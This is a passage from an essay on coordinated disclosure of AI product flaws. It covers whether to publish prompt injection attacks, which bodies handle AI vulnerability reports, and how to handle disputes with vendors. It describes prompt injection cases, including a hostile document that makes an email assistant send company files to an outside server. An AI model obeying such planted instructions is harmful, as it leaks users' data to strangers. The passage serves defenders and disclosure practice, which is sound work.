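Some researchers think the whole procedure is a poor fit for prompt injection. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that vendors can't fix prompt injection, and that blocking one prompt protects hardly anyone because another will appear, often the same day. Calling the problem "fixed" then misleads customers about the risk they are taking. On this view, a successful prompt shows what harm an agent's power can lead to, and customers need to see this demonstrated in public. The paper would keep private reports for the agent's architecture, where a vendor may have taken a risk without noticing.

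Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler quotes an argument that publishing successful prompts makes things considerably worse, because no patch exists and the prompts can be varied almost endlessly. Miessler replies that defenders can still learn from real attacks, and that imperfect safeguards are worth having.

The premise can't settle the matter because, as Thacker argued, vendors can usually repair the application around the model. For example, OpenAI could stop loading remote images from summarised pages and label links with the site they came from. Permiso's report titles pointed to those repairs. If Permiso had reported only the hostile instruction, OpenAI might have blocked that wording and closed the case.

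The 2025 essay compares prompts to malware, which defenders share publicly as soon as they can, usually as a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file). The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because publishing a hash lets defenders recognise a malicious file without giving anyone the file, while publishing a prompt gives readers the attack. Publishing a hash of the prompt instead would be useless against an attacker who changed one word, a problem the essay itself raises about blocking prompts.

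A reviewer should report one finding for each repairable weakness, with a few prompts as evidence, and leave out further rewordings of those prompts. If the vendor says it won't repair the weakness, there is little reason to wait, and the reviewer should tell customers about it. The reviewer can leave the exact prompt out of the public post unless others need it to check the claim.

### Which coordinators take AI flaws?

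In the United States, CISA used to rely on VINCE, which CERT/CC hosts at Carnegie Mellon University. On 17 September 2026, CISA opened its own platform, VINCE-NT. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) says the new platform has stronger support for cases involving several parties. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use it. According to the notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, people may still contact CERT/CC and use the old portal, so a reviewer now has to choose between the two portals.

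In July, Hale (2026) reported in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* that Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. It followed an executive order of 2 June. CISA and the Treasury later launched software for it that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). Reports that qualify become ordinary CISA cases. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had promised too much, although the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle has no special route for flaws in AI products.

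FLARE-AI's plan to send one report to every affected vendor would suit a case like LayerX's, where the reviewer had to contact six companies. But FLARE-AI still has few recipients, and wider delivery wouldn't settle a dispute over whether the report is right.

| Route | Best use in a dispute | AI flaws that aren't software bugs |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | A silent vendor, several vendors, or a need for mediation | Uncertain; its criteria refer to vulnerabilities, so ask first |
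| CISA's VINCE-NT | A security flaw that needs a CVE number or a public advisory | Only if the flaw might qualify for a CVE number |
| Gold Eagle | Large numbers of reports that need checking and sorting | No separate route; reports must meet CISA's requirements |
| FLARE-AI | One flaw in several vendors' models | Yes, including harm without an attacker |

CISA lists AI among the technologies it covers. The legal definition it works under includes anything in hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control. This clearly covers the email assistant's leak, because a stranger's document gets company files past the vendor's safeguards, but not a chatbot that gives worse advice to one ethnic group. VINCE-NT is for vulnerabilities "which may receive a CVE ID", according to CISA, quoted in SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated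 vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

Cattell and Ghosh (2024) pointed out that many important reports of bias fall outside the accepted definition of a vulnerability, and that a flaw in a machine-learning model must meet a statistical threshold to count. They proposed a separate procedure for AI flaws. Until one exists, a reviewer's options for reporting bias or harmful content are FLARE-AI, the vendor and the press.

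CISA wants AI companies to be more involved in the CVE catalogue. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads its vulnerability coordination branch, said in April that they "should be better represented", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Their involvement might lead to public entries for more AI flaws. But a vendor that issues its own CVE numbers also makes the first decision on flaws in its own products, so reviewers would need to use the programme's appeals process more often.

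### AI has made waiting riskier

A 90-day wait protects users only while few other people know about the flaw. AI tools now help many people search the same code, and one flaw drew eleven reports in six weeks. At that rate, a vendor would receive about 24 reports before the 90 days ran out. The number of people who find a flaw in order to exploit it is unknown, because they don't report it.

The period after a fix has become riskier too. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor repaired, then attack users who haven't updated. With AI, getting from a patch to a working exploit has taken as little as 30 minutes. Project Zero withholds the reviewer's explanation for an extra 30 days, but such an attacker no longer needs it.

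Most attackers are slower than that, judging by the median of 80 days in VulnCheck's figures. The fast cases are a good reason to shorten the wait for particular flaws, but a weaker reason to abandon the 90-day wait. A second independent report should shorten the wait because it shows that the flaw is easy to find. Evidence of an actual attack should cut the wait to days, such as the seven that Project Zero allows.

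When a vendor fixes a hosted AI product, outsiders get no patch to study, so the reviewer can publish as soon as a retest confirms the fix. But updates to coding agents that run on users' machines can reveal the flaw, just as updates to any other program can.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies told the US government first. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both will finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

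Withholding the methods is easy to justify here. No single vendor can repair such a widely used algorithm, and replacing it takes years, so a 90-day limit would expire long before most users were safe. Organisations can also act without the details, because the remedy is to adopt existing standards.

Outsiders can't check the claim while the finding is withheld. Britain's cybersecurity agency partly made up for this by confirming that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The agency has its own cryptographers and no product to sell, so it is much more credible than either company. But the US government briefed the agency, and that briefing could have been anything from a short summary to the full mathematics. Anyone who confirms a withheld finding should state what they received, whether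 they repeated the result themselves, and which parts they took on trust.

Secrecy also allows rumours to spread. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the public learned only from a *Financial Times* report that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The companies could have reduced the alarm by naming more of the widely used systems that are safe, as long as the list didn't reveal which ones aren't.

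Few findings in AI products justify this much secrecy. The email assistant's leak doesn't, because the vendor could close it in days. When a finding does qualify, the reviewer should announce who is affected and what they can do, name the body that checked the finding, and set a date for reconsidering what to withhold. That date should be soon, because if two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third may too.

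The reviewer can also publish a hash of the full write-up. When the write-up comes out, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves what the reviewer had written when they published the hash, but not that they were right.

### What to say about the dispute

Anyone publishing a disputed finding should tell readers exactly what the vendor disagrees with. Permiso's timeline gives OpenAI's labels and their dates, which is more than many posts offer. But it doesn't quote OpenAI's reasons, so readers can't tell why OpenAI first labeled the report "Not Applicable".

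The reviewer should send the vendor the passage about the dispute before publication, allow perhaps five working days for a reply, and print a short reply unedited. A paraphrase won't do, because the dispute may depend on a single word. If the two sides have kept a disagreement record, most of the passage already exists. For the email assistant, suppose the vendor has neither fixed the leak nor run the folder test that it agreed to in April. The post could say:

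> A stranger's document can make the assistant send company files to an outside server when web access is on. This happened in 5 of 50 runs on 8–10 April 2026, and again in a test on 19 June. The reviewer reported the image weakness on 24 March and this path on 10 April. The reviewer rates the leak High. The vendor rates it Low and wrote on 17 June: "Nine attempts in ten fail, and the assistant cannot open other folders." The vendor agreed to test which folders the attack reaches but had sent no results by 22 June. Administrators can prevent the leak by turning web access off. The reviewer has withheld the hostile document but will give it to other researchers who need to check the result.

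The test on 19 June matters because the vendor might have changed the product since April. A reviewer who skips it could publish a warning about a leak that no longer exists, and the vendor would be right to complain.
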